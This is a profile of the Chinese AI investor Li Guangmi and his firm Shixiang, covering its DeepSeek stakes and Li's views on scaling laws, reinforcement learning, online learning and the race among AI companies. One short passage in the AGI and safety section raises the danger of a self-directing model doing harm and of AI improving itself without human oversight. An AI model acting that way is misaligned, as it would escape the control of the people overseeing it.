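# Li Guangmi and Shixiang: a Chinese AI investor's views on AGI, scaling and the US-China model race

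## Li Guangmi, his firm and its research

Li Guangmi (李广密) is a Chinese technology investor and a commentator on artificial intelligence (AI). He founded and runs Shixiang (拾象), a Beijing firm that buys stakes in large technology companies and publishes research under the name Overseas Unicorn (海外独角兽). He also appears regularly on a podcast by the journalist Zhang Xiaojun (张小珺), where they review the companies that build large AI models. He focuses on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He discusses how the models improve, who will make money from them, and whether China's laboratories can catch up with the American companies that lead the field.

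### From Sequoia China to Shixiang

Li joined the technology, media and telecoms team of Sequoia China, an offshoot of the American venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, after graduating in 2015. He founded Shixiang in late 2019. These dates and most of what follows about the firm's business come from F4 Fund's *Shixiang Capital*, an investor directory entry last revised in September 2026. Directories compile what firms and newspapers have already published, so this entry is fairly reliable on how Shixiang describes itself but less so on what it owns. In June 2025 Li spoke at the AI Day of HongShan, as Sequoia China now calls itself.

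Shixiang invests in companies that are already enormous, unlike a typical venture capital firm, which puts small sums into many new companies and hopes that one becomes enormous. Its clients are Chinese internet companies and entrepreneurs who want to own technology businesses around the world, and many of them presumably have all the start-up risk they need at home. A late stake costs more and has less room to multiply, but the buyer can study a product with customers, revenue and rivals, while the backer of a tiny start-up has little to study besides its team.

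There is also an argument from the technology. Shixiang holds that intelligence, meaning what AI can do, is the most important variable in the current technology cycle. If that is right, and if only a handful of companies can raise enough money to build the best models, then most of the gains will go to those companies, and buying the right company late is better than buying the wrong one early. The argument depends heavily on the second condition.

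The firm buys new shares from companies in funding rounds and existing shares from earlier holders. In funding rounds, it usually follows other investors and does not set the terms. F4 Fund also mentions a "long-only" fund of roughly $500 million and a strategy called 一二级联动, which the directory takes to mean combining the two kinds of purchase. Chinese financiers ordinarily use that phrase for linking private and public markets, so the firm may well hold listed shares too.

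F4 Fund's investor directory lists Shixiang as having $1.5 billion under management and more than $1 billion invested in over 20 private companies, including TikTok's owner ByteDance, the rocket company SpaceX and the games developer Epic Games. The directory is the only source for those three holdings. It also gives a "combined portfolio valuation" above $600 billion, which must be the value of the whole companies, since Shixiang's stakes are worth a tiny fraction of that. The firm has between 11 and 50 staff, with offices in Beijing, Shanghai and Hong Kong and some people in Silicon Valley.

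### Overseas Unicorn

Shixiang calls itself "research first", and its motto is "Research the curve. Bet the decade." Its analysts work on four themes: AGI laboratories, robotics, AI for science, and software designed for AI systems to use. They publish much of their research for free. Overseas Unicorn has put out nearly 200 long reports, a podcast and quarterly surveys of the field, according to F4 Fund. It also publishes interviews. Zhong Kaiqi (钟凯祺), who leads the firm's AI research, writes and presents much of this material with Li.

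Shixiang probably gives its research away because this helps it gain access to founders. A founder who can choose among many investors has some reason to prefer one who understands the technology and whose reports other founders read. Shixiang's conversations with these founders then inform its next report. Publishing the research also lets Shixiang's clients see what they are paying for.

The quarterly survey of August 2025 illustrates the method. Its first observation is that the leading laboratories had begun to diverge in what they were building. If they are heading in different directions, a single ranking of models no longer settles which company is ahead. The survey then turns to moats, investors' term for what protects an AI product when better technology does not, such as users' habits or a strong sales channel. Finally, it proposes a model portfolio, a suggested division of money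 among AI companies. The commercial judgement depends on the technical one, and the portfolio depends on both, so a mistake about the technology also affects the portfolio. But because the reasoning is explicit, a reader who rejects the technical judgement can work out which bets to drop. F4 Fund treats the model portfolio, which includes Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, as commentary and not as a list of what Shixiang owns.

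Other surveys map the field. *The New AGI Landscape 2026 Q1* covers it layer by layer, from the laboratories to the infrastructure that serves language models and the applications on top.

### The Quarterly Report and the AGI-Next panel

Li's other outlet is the Quarterly Report (全球大模型季报), his recurring conversation with Zhang about the large-model industry. It runs on her interview podcast, which began in April 2022 and, according to Pod Engine's *张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录*, had reached 161 episodes by October 2026. Episodes last two to seven hours. Zhang is a financial journalist who has won 13 reporting prizes, including awards from the Society of Publishers in Asia in three successive years. The format gives Li room to reason aloud, and listeners hear many guesses that a written report would have left out.

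Hard figures on his audience are scarce. Pod Engine counts 17 ratings for the podcast on the American version of Apple Podcasts and 33 on Spotify. Those numbers are low for a major show, but they exclude the domestic apps that listeners in mainland China mostly use. F4 Fund describes Li as widely quoted in the Chinese technology and financial press, though the people who agree to talk with him are better evidence of his standing.

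On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu, a Beijing AI company that had recently gone public, held the AGI-Next summit in Beijing. The keynote speakers were Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist; Yang Zhilin, chief executive of Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models; Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models; and Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher then at Tencent. Li then moderated a panel with Tang, Lin, the computer scientist Yang Qiang and, by video link, Yao. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese laboratory, sent nobody. English readers mostly know the event through ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, a translation that cuts the 40-page Chinese transcript by half. A moderator's questions are weak evidence of his own beliefs, because his job includes raising views he may not share.

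### Some technical terms

Li and his guests take a small technical vocabulary for granted. A large language model starts out as a program for predicting text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, it works through a vast quantity of writing and adjusts its internal numbers, its parameters, so as to predict each next token, a token being a short piece of text. Its errors shrink in a regular way as developers use more computing power, more data and more parameters, and researchers call this regularity a scaling law. One common form is

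L = E + aC^(−b)

where L is the prediction error, C is the computing power that goes into training, E is the error that no amount of computing removes, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to experiments. The exponent b is small. If it is 0.05, ten times the computing power still leaves 89 per cent of the removable error, and a hundred times leaves 79 per cent. Progress of this sort is predictable, which investors like, and each step costs a multiple of the one before, which is why the laboratories need investors. Developers also use small models to try out ideas for large ones. Lin said at AGI-Next that his team tested on a model with 1.8 billion parameters because it could not afford to run every experiment on one with 7 billion.

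Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes after pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Tang gave the example of GLM-4.5, a model Zhipu released in July 2025. Users asked it to write a playable version of the game *Plants vs. Zombies* from a single request, and the result was full of bugs. Zhipu then collected many programming environments in which a computer can check whether code works, trained the model against those checks, with some worked examples added, and got very good scores on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software. In self-play RL, the model generates its own attempts or opponents and learns from the results.

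An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with tools, for instance by writing a program, running it and fixing what fails. Moonshot's Kimi K2 could make two or three hundred tool calls in one task, according to ChinaTalk's summary of Yang Zhilin's talk. Online learning, or continual learning, means that a model keeps learning from experience after its release. Tang listed it among the things people still did far better than models.

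### Shixiang's money in DeepSeek

DeepSeek became famous in early 2025 for its V3 and R1 models, but took no outside investment until 2026. Keeping staff had become harder because rival start-ups were luring its researchers with stock options and high valuations, Fortune (2026) reported. The first round raised about 51 billion yuan, or $7.5 billion. 新浪网's *Deepseek首轮融资，梁文锋或出资约200亿元* (2026) relays a report by the technology outlet 36Kr that names Shixiang among the investors. The *STAR Market Daily*, a Chinese financial newspaper, also places Shixiang in the round. The directory F4 Fund puts Shixiang's share at 1.5 billion yuan, but this figure is less well supported than Shixiang's participation.

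The terms were unusually favourable to the founder, Liang Wenfeng. Investors put their money into a partnership that Liang manages rather than into DeepSeek itself, received no votes, and may not sell for five years. Reuters reported these terms, citing the technology publication The Information, but could not verify them. Company registrations have since confirmed the partnership, but the only evidence for the five-year restriction is still press reports. The one exception was China's national AI investment fund, which invested directly, received votes, and is not subject to the five-year restriction.

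Estimates of DeepSeek's value after this round range from about 330 billion to almost 400 billion yuan. The best-supported figure, more than 350 billion, comes from Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026), which bases it on a stock exchange filing by a luggage maker that had invested through a fund. The state fund paid about 0.98 billion yuan for a stake that 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) puts at about 0.28 per cent, which also implies a value of about 350 billion.

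A second round followed within months. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026), published by the business outlet Yicai, cites press accounts that it raised about 105.5 billion yuan at a valuation of 615.5 billion; DeepSeek had not commented on the figures. Shixiang invested again, and one of its funds holds 3.3479 per cent of the new holding vehicle, according to business registrations cited in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) in the *STAR Market Daily* of 19 November. The vehicle owns 17.265 per cent of DeepSeek, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026), so Shixiang's indirect stake in the company from this round is about 0.58 per cent.

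The registrations do not give the price Shixiang paid, but it can be estimated from the other partners' shares. Tencent reportedly paid 10 billion yuan for 9.5653 per cent of the vehicle, and the investment firm Monolith paid about 7.5 billion for 7.1740 per cent. At the same rate, Shixiang would have paid 3.5 billion. With the 1.5 billion from the first round, its total investment is 5 billion yuan, or over $700 million. Shortly before the purchase, F4 Fund had put Shixiang's assets at $1.5 billion. Some of the money may have come from clients specifically for this purchase. Monolith financed its share this way, through a fund whose backers include 13 listed companies. Even so, DeepSeek is now a very large part of the firm's business. Shixiang's two stakes together come to roughly 0.9 per cent of DeepSeek.

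### How the stakes bear on the commentary

Li has an incentive to talk up the companies he invests in. The lock-up limits his ability to praise DeepSeek and then sell to the people who believed him. On the reported terms, Shixiang cannot sell its first-round stake until 2031, even if DeepSeek lists in 2027, as the press expects. But a fund manager can gain from a good story without selling. Clients judge the firm by the paper value of its holdings, and new clients come because they find its view of AI persuasive. That view is inherently bullish, and a firm that has told its clients to bet the decade on machine intelligence would find it hard to announce that progress had stalled.

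Dependence on DeepSeek's goodwill may matter more. DeepSeek vets its investors, and 杨 reports that it turned down one backer whom several funds had been courting and allowed almost no negotiation. First-round investors got priority in the second round. An investor who hopes to join the next round has a strong reason to keep harsh judgements private, and readers will not notice the omission.

The same closeness can make the commentary better. Someone who talks to the people training the models hears about failed experiments and changes of plan long before they show up in a product. Someone with 5 billion yuan at stake, much of it other people's, also has a strong motive to get the facts right. It is unclear how much Shixiang learns from DeepSeek in particular. TrendForce reported that first-round investors would receive privileged financial information, while 杨 found that participants in the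 second round got rather little material from the company. Li also cannot publish what he learns in confidence, so his best information may shape his opinions without appearing as evidence for them.

According to F4 Fund, Shixiang publishes neither the size of its investments nor how it decides on them. The details of its DeepSeek stakes have come from business registrations and the press. Shixiang has also invested in ByteDance, whose AI models compete with DeepSeek's. The public does not know when it did so, so Li may have made any of his remarks about ByteDance as a part-owner. The AGI-Next panel and a closed-door discussion of DeepSeek that Shixiang held in early 2025 both came before the firm's first known investment in DeepSeek. Since June 2026, Li has commented on DeepSeek as a part-owner.

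## His account of how AI gets better

Li's view of what drives progress in AI has changed with the field. In the fourth Quarterly Report, he argued that the scaling of language pretraining might be reaching a limit and that the leading laboratories were turning to self-play RL. He later named online learning as the next paradigm, or overall method of improving models, and became more cautious about AGI.

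### The self-play thesis

The argument for self-play RL is that it could relieve a shortage of training data. In pretraining, models learn from text that people have written, and the supply of good text grows far more slowly than the laboratories' computing power. With RL, a model generates its own training data. It can attempt one mathematics problem a thousand times while a program marks the answers, learn from the attempts that succeeded, and move on to harder problems. Go programs became superhuman in this way by playing against themselves. If language models can do the same, laboratories can turn computing power into training data, and progress will no longer depend on how much people write.

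On 12 September 2024, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, released o1, its first model trained with RL to reason at length before answering. Li's episode dates from about the same time, but it is uncertain whether he recorded it before the release. If he did, he deserves some credit for a forecast, though rumours had helped him a good deal. People outside OpenAI already knew the model as "Strawberry", according to Wenxuecity (2024), a Chinese-language news site. If he spoke afterwards, many others were already discussing the same idea. Within two days of the release, Wenxuecity published its article on whether self-play RL would be the new paradigm, and *万字长文推演OpenAI o1 self-play RL 技术路线*, by the Alibaba engineer 曹 (2024), soon explained at length how such a system might work.

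The thesis holds up well as a description of what OpenAI was doing. 曹 pointed out that o1 came with two new scaling laws, one for the computing power used for RL during training and one for the computing power used to think about each answer. OpenAI's later model o3 had about the same pretraining loss (the error that scaling laws describe) as its GPT-4o, but scored 149 on a measure of general capability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gap to RL. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 probably took less computing power to train than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on the later stages of training a smaller model.

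The phrase "the leading laboratories" was too broad in 2024, because laboratories other than OpenAI moved later. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that is still running, that progress on Epoch AI's capability index roughly doubled in speed around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but that only OpenAI's models sped up then. Anthropic's models sped up in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same RL speed-up a year later, while others credit AI's help with programming.

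The word "self-play" fits less well. In the loose sense, it means that a model learns from its own attempts, which is true of nearly all RL on language models. In the strict sense, the model also sets its own problems or acts as its own opponent, and the best-known successes did not need that. Zhipu's coding model, for example, practised in programming environments that the company had collected. Researchers are still working on the strict version. *SPELL*, by Yang, Shen and colleagues, has a single model write questions about long documents, answer them and check the answers. But a model can easily set itself work that teaches it nothing. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that self-play improves a model only if the material it generates contains new information that the model is able to learn. Problems it can already solve do not meet that condition, and neither do problems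 whose answers it cannot check.

Both kinds of RL also need a score. Scoring is easy in mathematics and coding, but hard where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked models to design new evaluations for its researchers, who judged none of them useful. Wenxuecity had made a similar complaint about o1 in the model's first week, saying it was excellent at problems with fixed answers but not much use for anything else.

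### How much was left in pretraining

In January 2026, opening the AGI-Next discussion of the next paradigm, Li said that many people thought pretraining had delivered 70 to 80 per cent of its potential gains. He put RL at perhaps 40 to 50 per cent, with a lot of room left in data and training environments. ChinaTalk's translators warn that the first figure is an idiom meaning that the easy gains are gone. But investors and laboratories do make decisions based on such impressions, so it matters what the percentages could refer to.

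For pretraining, "70 to 80 per cent" most naturally refers to the share of the removable error in the scaling law that has been eliminated. With the exponent of 0.05 used earlier, removing three-quarters of that error takes 4^20, or about a trillion, times the original computing power. Halving the remainder takes about a million times more again. On this reading, the figure would mean that pretraining was finished for practical purposes.

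That holds only while the method stays the same, but methods change. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and each year's public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model design. They worked at a tiny scale with public recipes, so the ratio may differ inside a large laboratory. Still, nobody in 2019 could have known what fraction of pretraining's gains remained, because most of the later gains depended on data sets that did not yet exist.

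A percentage makes somewhat more sense for RL. As Wolfe, in *RL Scaling Laws for LLMs*, explains, "scaling law" has a completely different definition there. A study by Meta, which Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *Unlocking LLM RL Scaling*, summarises, found that performance follows an S-shaped curve as RL computing grows. One way of writing such a curve is

P = P₀ + (A − P₀) / (1 + (M/C)^k)

where P is performance, P₀ is performance before RL, A is the ceiling, C is the computing power spent on RL, M is the amount that yields half the possible gain, and k sets the steepness. If RL had delivered 40 to 50 per cent of its gains, it would be just below the midpoint, where multiplying the computing power helps most. But each training recipe and set of tasks has its own ceiling, so the figure cannot describe RL as a whole. ChinaTalk's wording also allows another reading, on which RL unlocks 40 to 50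 per cent of what pretraining left over. That would be only 8 to 15 per cent of the total, which is hard to square with Li's remark about how much room there was. On any reading the two percentages have no common unit.

A better test came soon after, in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The loss is measured as log-perplexity, which is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token, so lower is better (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

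Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to these data for METR. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This means the typical probability given to the correct token rose by 2 per cent a year before February and at a rate of 17 per cent a year afterwards. At the old rate, the three years of pretraining Li had spoken of would lower log-perplexity by 0.066, which takes about five months at the new rate. This acceleration could not have happened if pretraining had already delivered 70 to 80 per cent of its gains by January 2026.

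The estimate was a fair summary of the evidence available at the time. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss, though they were released almost three years apart. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training. Informed outsiders drew the same inference as the people Li quoted. In an earlier article, *The State of Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Raschka took the muted response to GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4 as a sign that scaling model size and data alone was approaching its limits. The AGI-Next panel met about a month before the trend ended.

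The break may be misleading. Mowshowitz reports that the Oxford researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. The sample of code is small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens, which may have hidden some earlier progress. A model trained on more code will also predict code better without necessarily improving at much else. Anthropic's loss has fallen over time too, as its chief science officer showed in December (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), but a falling curve is weaker evidence than a sudden acceleration.

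The cause of the acceleration matters more for Li's estimate. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research bearing fruit at once. On this account, the acceleration comes from a backlog of gains arriving together, and the pace should slow again. This is probably the best available explanation, but it doesn't justify Li's estimate, because an observer would mistake a backlog of gains for a method near its limit.

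Capability did not speed up sevenfold either. METR's researchers have since suggested that the loss data break from their trend, while two broad capability indices do not, because models differ in how much they gain from using more output tokens to think for longer. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) notes that METR offers this only as a hypothesis. So pretraining had much more room to improve models than the estimate implied, but it is harder to say how much more useful the models became as a result.

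### Online learning and the panel's answers

Today's models mostly stop learning when their developers release them. A model may spend a day working with a company's software and start the next day with the same parameters. Notes and long context (the text a model can take into account at once) help, but a human employee also gets better with practice. Online learning would let a model do the same. It might also extend to work that nobody can write an automatic test for in advance, because experience would supply the feedback. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek also stresses continual learning.

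At AGI-Next Li asked what a third paradigm might look like. Yao Shunyu replied that self-learning is a problem of data and tasks more than of method, and that the phrase covers several things: a chatbot that adapts to its user, a coding model that gets to know one company's systems, and a system that learns a science from scratch as a doctoral student does. He thought it was already happening, since Claude had written 95 per cent of the code of its own project, and he expected the change to be gradual. Li then asked which practical problems remained, and suggested long context and running many copies of a model in parallel as possible factors. Yao said the biggest obstacle was imagination. He also pointed to an early sign of self-learning that he thought people had overlooked, which was that the coding tool Cursor was retraining every few hours on its users' latest data.

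Cursor is a good example because the model changes with the experience of being used. Claude's code is a weaker example. An AI that improves the software around it may greatly speed up its developer's work, but its parameters stay the same, so the model itself hasn't learned.

Lin Junyang agreed that self-learning would be central to the next paradigm but thought the current one still had plenty of room to improve. In Geopolitechs' translation, *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, he said that RL was still at an early stage and that nobody had fully scaled the computing power behind it. He was unimpressed by the memory features companies were adding to chatbots, which mostly recalled past events, and expected anything better to take at least another year.

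Tang Jie said a laboratory might increase its training data from 30 terabytes to 100, and spend one or two billion, for very little return. Reinforcement learning still brought gains, he said, though smaller ones than before. He proposed judging methods by "intelligence efficiency", the gain in intelligence for each unit of resources. Diminishing returns follow from the scaling law, in which one more unit of computing power C yields an improvement of abC^(−b−1). If b is 0.05, a laboratory that has increased its computing power tenfold gets about one-eleventh as much from each additional unit. Tang was confident that the pressure to become more efficient would produce a new paradigm in 2026.

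Lin and Tang can both be right about RL, since a method can have a lot of room to improve and still gain little for the computing power it uses. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimates from OpenAI's published results that RL training needs about 10,000 times more computing power to match the gain from a hundredfold increase in the computing power used to answer questions. The early gains took little computing power because laboratories had started from almost none. OpenAI staff said that o3 took ten times as much training compute as o1, and a 10,000-fold increase would take four such steps. Ord expects increases of this size to become impractical soon, which supports Tang's view.

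Li sided with Tang and added his own reason. He said that computing power at each leading company was growing about tenfold a year, and that with more talent and more experiments something might suddenly break through. His argument is about the rate of discovery, and it is no particular reason to expect the experiments to discover online learning. Pretraining, the oldest method on the list, produced the best-documented acceleration of the following months.

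On the panel, Yao asked what a model would have to do to convince people that it had achieved self-learning. He suggested a trading system that made a lot of money, or the solution to a scientific problem that humans had failed to solve. Neither would prove self-learning, because a model that stopped learning at release could do both. gw guesses that the OpenAI model that solved "NS", evidently the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid flow, shared its pretraining with GPT-6.2 Astra. A result like that shows how much existing methods can do.

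A better test would start with three identical copies of one model. The first works for several months and keeps adjusting its parameters as it goes. The second stays as it was at release but can search a complete record of the first copy's work, so that the benefit of having those records isn't mistaken for learning. The third is periodically retrained on the same record with the same computing power, which is close to Cursor's method. All three then attempt unfamiliar tasks, including some in fields where none of them has worked. If the first copy does best and its lead keeps growing predictably with experience, online learning has its own scaling law and deserves to be called a paradigm. If its lead levels off after a few weeks, or disappears outside the jobs it has practised, Yao's description is better.

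### AGI and safety

Li's caution about AGI and his optimism at the panel are compatible. Someone who thinks AGI needs another paradigm will expect it later than someone who thinks present methods are enough, even if he hopes to see the new paradigm within a year. It is unclear how much later Li expects AGI, since in ChinaTalk's translation he speaks of China's "AGI industry" without defining the term or giving a date.

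Li said that agents could already work in the background for three to five hours and do what took a person one or two days, and that researchers he had talked to expected them to manage one or two weeks' work in 2026. This was the closest he came to giving a timetable. In METR's original measurements, the length of task that models could complete doubled every four months. At that rate, the fivefold increase in working days would take about nine months, so the researchers were in effect expecting the trend to continue. Agents that met this expectation would still be far short of AGI, because METR's tasks mostly had clear measures of success, and models still do worse at work that calls for judgement.

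Li said little about safety at the panel, even when a guest raised it. Lin warned that a model able to decide for itself what to do might do something harmful, which he considered a greater danger than offensive content. He compared building one to raising a child, who needs values as well as abilities. Li then asked only which would produce the first breakthrough in self-learning, self-improvement or automated AI researchers. This is weak evidence that he was indifferent to safety, since a moderator has a list of topics to get through. But leading developers treat AI self-improvement as a safety problem in its own right. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss data partly to help companies agree on common limits, and Kaplan writes that they must avoid AI improving itself without human oversight.

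## His account of which AI companies will win

Li has given three accounts of who will win the AI race. In the fifth Quarterly Report, which looked ahead to 2025 and 2026, he said the companies behind the leading chatbots would all end up competing to become the next Google. In the eighth, 张小珺Jùn|商业访谈录's *大模型季报跨年对谈* (2025), he described an "AI war" in which OpenAI and Google take turns in the lead. In the ninth (14 April 2026), he called coding the second act of AGI and said Anthropic led because it had chosen coding early.

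### The next Google

Google makes its money as an intermediary between people and what they are looking for. A chatbot that answers them directly could take over that role and the advertising revenue that comes with it, so every company with a popular chatbot has a reason to try.

The contest over search did begin in 2025. In his review of the year, the programmer Simon Willison named coding and search as the two kinds of agent that broke through. Tools that spent 15 minutes or more compiling a report were popular at first, but lost popularity once OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking and Google's "AI mode" could do about as well in much less time.

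Recent evidence suggests that Google has a good chance of keeping the position that the phrase "next Google" implies it will lose. In December 2025 Li said ChatGPT had about 1.4 billion monthly users and 480 to 500 million daily users, while Google's Gemini had about 90 million daily users. The Information (2026) reported that the Gemini app had 1 billion monthly users by 11 August 2026, less than a month after Google had given a figure of 950 million. In June 2026 the newsletter issue *Zhipu’s GLM-5.2 is the new top open model* had noted that OpenAI was losing share to Google and Anthropic.

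The forecast of convergence did worse because it left out Anthropic. Shixiang's own analysts had seen the companies diverging in 2024, in a comparison published by the business site Huxiu. OpenAI was working on cheaper models and on images, sound and video; its GPT-4o mini cost 1/150 as much as the first GPT-4. Anthropic was concentrating on reasoning, especially coding, and the analysts were sure it would not add video generation. Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2025* likewise predicted that model companies would become more distinct, each with its own strengths. Li could have made this better forecast from his own firm's research.

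### The AI war

Li prefers to call the spending on AI a "war" rather than a "bubble". He thinks each company spends because a rival that gets ahead may leave it with nothing, not because investors are overpaying by mistake, and he accepts that the losers will lose their capital. He also expects a balance of power, in which other companies gather against Google or OpenAI when either grows stronger. This produces the two alliances and the changes of lead.

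This is less reassuring for investors than it sounds. Suppose several equally strong companies compete for a prize worth V, and each must spend its money whether or not it wins. Economists call this an all-pay auction. In equilibrium, the companies' expected spending adds up to V, so their backers as a group should expect no profit, even if nobody makes a mistake. A company can expect a profit only if it has an advantage over the others, such as cheaper chips or existing customers.

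That condition favours Google. The Chinese brokerage 东吴证券 (2026) argued in January that OpenAI's technical lead was weakening, while Google had its own chips, YouTube's data and the research of its laboratory, DeepMind. Li was more optimistic about OpenAI. He called it the only company with a chance of challenging Google and thought it would have no trouble with cash for two or three years, though he acknowledged that $1.4 trillion of spending commitments was a lot to fund. His cash forecast has held for its first year. OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round at a valuation of $840 billion including the new money, according to S&P Global (2026). Amazon promised $50 billion of this, but $35 billion of that depends on undisclosed conditions.

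Li's estimate for 2030 is more fragile. He supposed that ChatGPT might have 4 billion users and that 10 per cent of them would pay $200 a year, which gives $80 billion. He thought this reasonable because Microsoft Office has 300 to 400 million paying users, though he noted that employers pay for many of them. The share of users who paid for AI subscriptions rose from 1.2 per cent in 2024 to 3 per cent in 2025, according to CompoTech Asia's *AI Large Model AI agent*. At 3 per cent, Li's sum comes to $24 billion. Zhang concluded in her next question that the rest of the money would have to come from replacing labour.

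The two alliances no longer describe the industry well. Amazon has long backed Anthropic and is now also one of OpenAI's largest investors, so at least one of the great powers backs two competitors. Li seems to have ranked Claude with GPT and Gemini in the top tier of models, ahead of xAI's and Meta's, but he didn't place it in either alliance. Four months later he thought Anthropic was winning.

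### Coding as the second act

Others held this view before Li. Sequoia's partner Sonya Huang told a conference on 2 May 2025 that coding had reached "screaming product-market fit", according to Sequoia Capital's *AI Ascent 2025*. Willison considers the quiet release of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025 the most important event of that year. Programmers' opinion of agents improved in the last months of 2025. The podcast host Robert Wiblin recalls that Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, called agents "slop" in October and "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession" two months later. In January 2026, while moderating the AGI-Next panel, Li remarked that Silicon Valley companies were specialising, some of them in coding or agents, according to Geopolitechs. In April he added a claim about where coding leads.

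One step in the argument, that a company strong in coding can extend its lead to other work done on a computer, is recognisably Li's. The conclusion also needs three premises that are common in the industry and that this report supplies: that computers can check code, that businesses will pay for it, and that it speeds up AI research.

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt, and automatic tests can provide one for code with little effort. In Longport's account of AGI-Next, Tang Jie of Zhipu contrasted programming in this respect with web tasks, which are less suited to a model's own exploration. But tests catch only the faults that somebody thought to test for. In August 2026, Willison (2026) had OpenAI's agent Codex build a game. It worked for 52 minutes and checked screenshots along the way, but missed the huge black spheres on the raccoons. Codex fixed them after Willison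 asked why they were there and told it to fix them.

There is strong evidence that businesses pay for AI models. Anthropic's annual recurring revenue (current subscriptions and usage scaled up to a year) rose from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July, according to ChainCatcher. Most of it came from companies that buy access to the models to build into their own products. Programming was the main use, and two customers, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, had brought in $1.4 billion, CompoTech Asia reports. Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year.

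Programmers have also changed how they work. In KrASIA's *Volcano Engine bets better models not lower prices*, an executive at Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, cites an analysis by Cursor. It found that Cursor's users mostly typed code themselves and accepted suggestions with the Tab key until Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, after which they mostly had agents write it.

The Information reports that Anthropic raised its 2026 revenue forecast by 20 per cent but put off the date when it expects to take in more cash than it spends. In August Willison linked to a report that companies were scrambling to spend less on AI.

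In the December episode, Li compared the step from coding to other work with Amazon's expansion beyond books. Selling books gave Amazon warehouses, a delivery network and customers, which it could then use to sell other goods. Similarly, a laboratory sets up data collection and training once, for chat or for code, and then adds abilities by adding data. Li said the leading companies were already doing this for presentations, spreadsheets and finance.

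The comparison is weakest when it comes to checking work. A warehouse that holds books can also hold toasters, but an AI lab needs a new way to score each new kind of work, and there is no test suite for a good financial analysis. The evidence so far is mixed. In a study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions, which the June newsletter covered, Anthropic found that people outside software engineering also succeeded with the tool, and that knowing the subject mattered more than knowing how to program. This widens the market for coding agents, but these people were still mostly using the agent to make software.

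Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reports a harder test, in which Epoch's researchers gave six recent models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand. None of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. They reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Claude Fable 5.2 also averaged 17 points more than OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks. So Li may be right that Anthropic's lead extends beyond code.

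The effect on AI research could matter most, because a laboratory whose models speed up its own research will get better models sooner. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, as Infobae reported in October from the company's securities filing, and each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Code is a poor measure of progress, since an agent can easily write more of it than a project needs. Anthropic published a more relevant estimate in a September post on measuring the pace of AI development. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind that figure. Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5 with 24 human experts on eight open-ended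 research tasks. The model was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempt on each task.

All this supports the claim that coding speeds up research, but it does not show that only Anthropic benefits. The sharp acceleration in pretraining that began in early 2026 happened at OpenAI.

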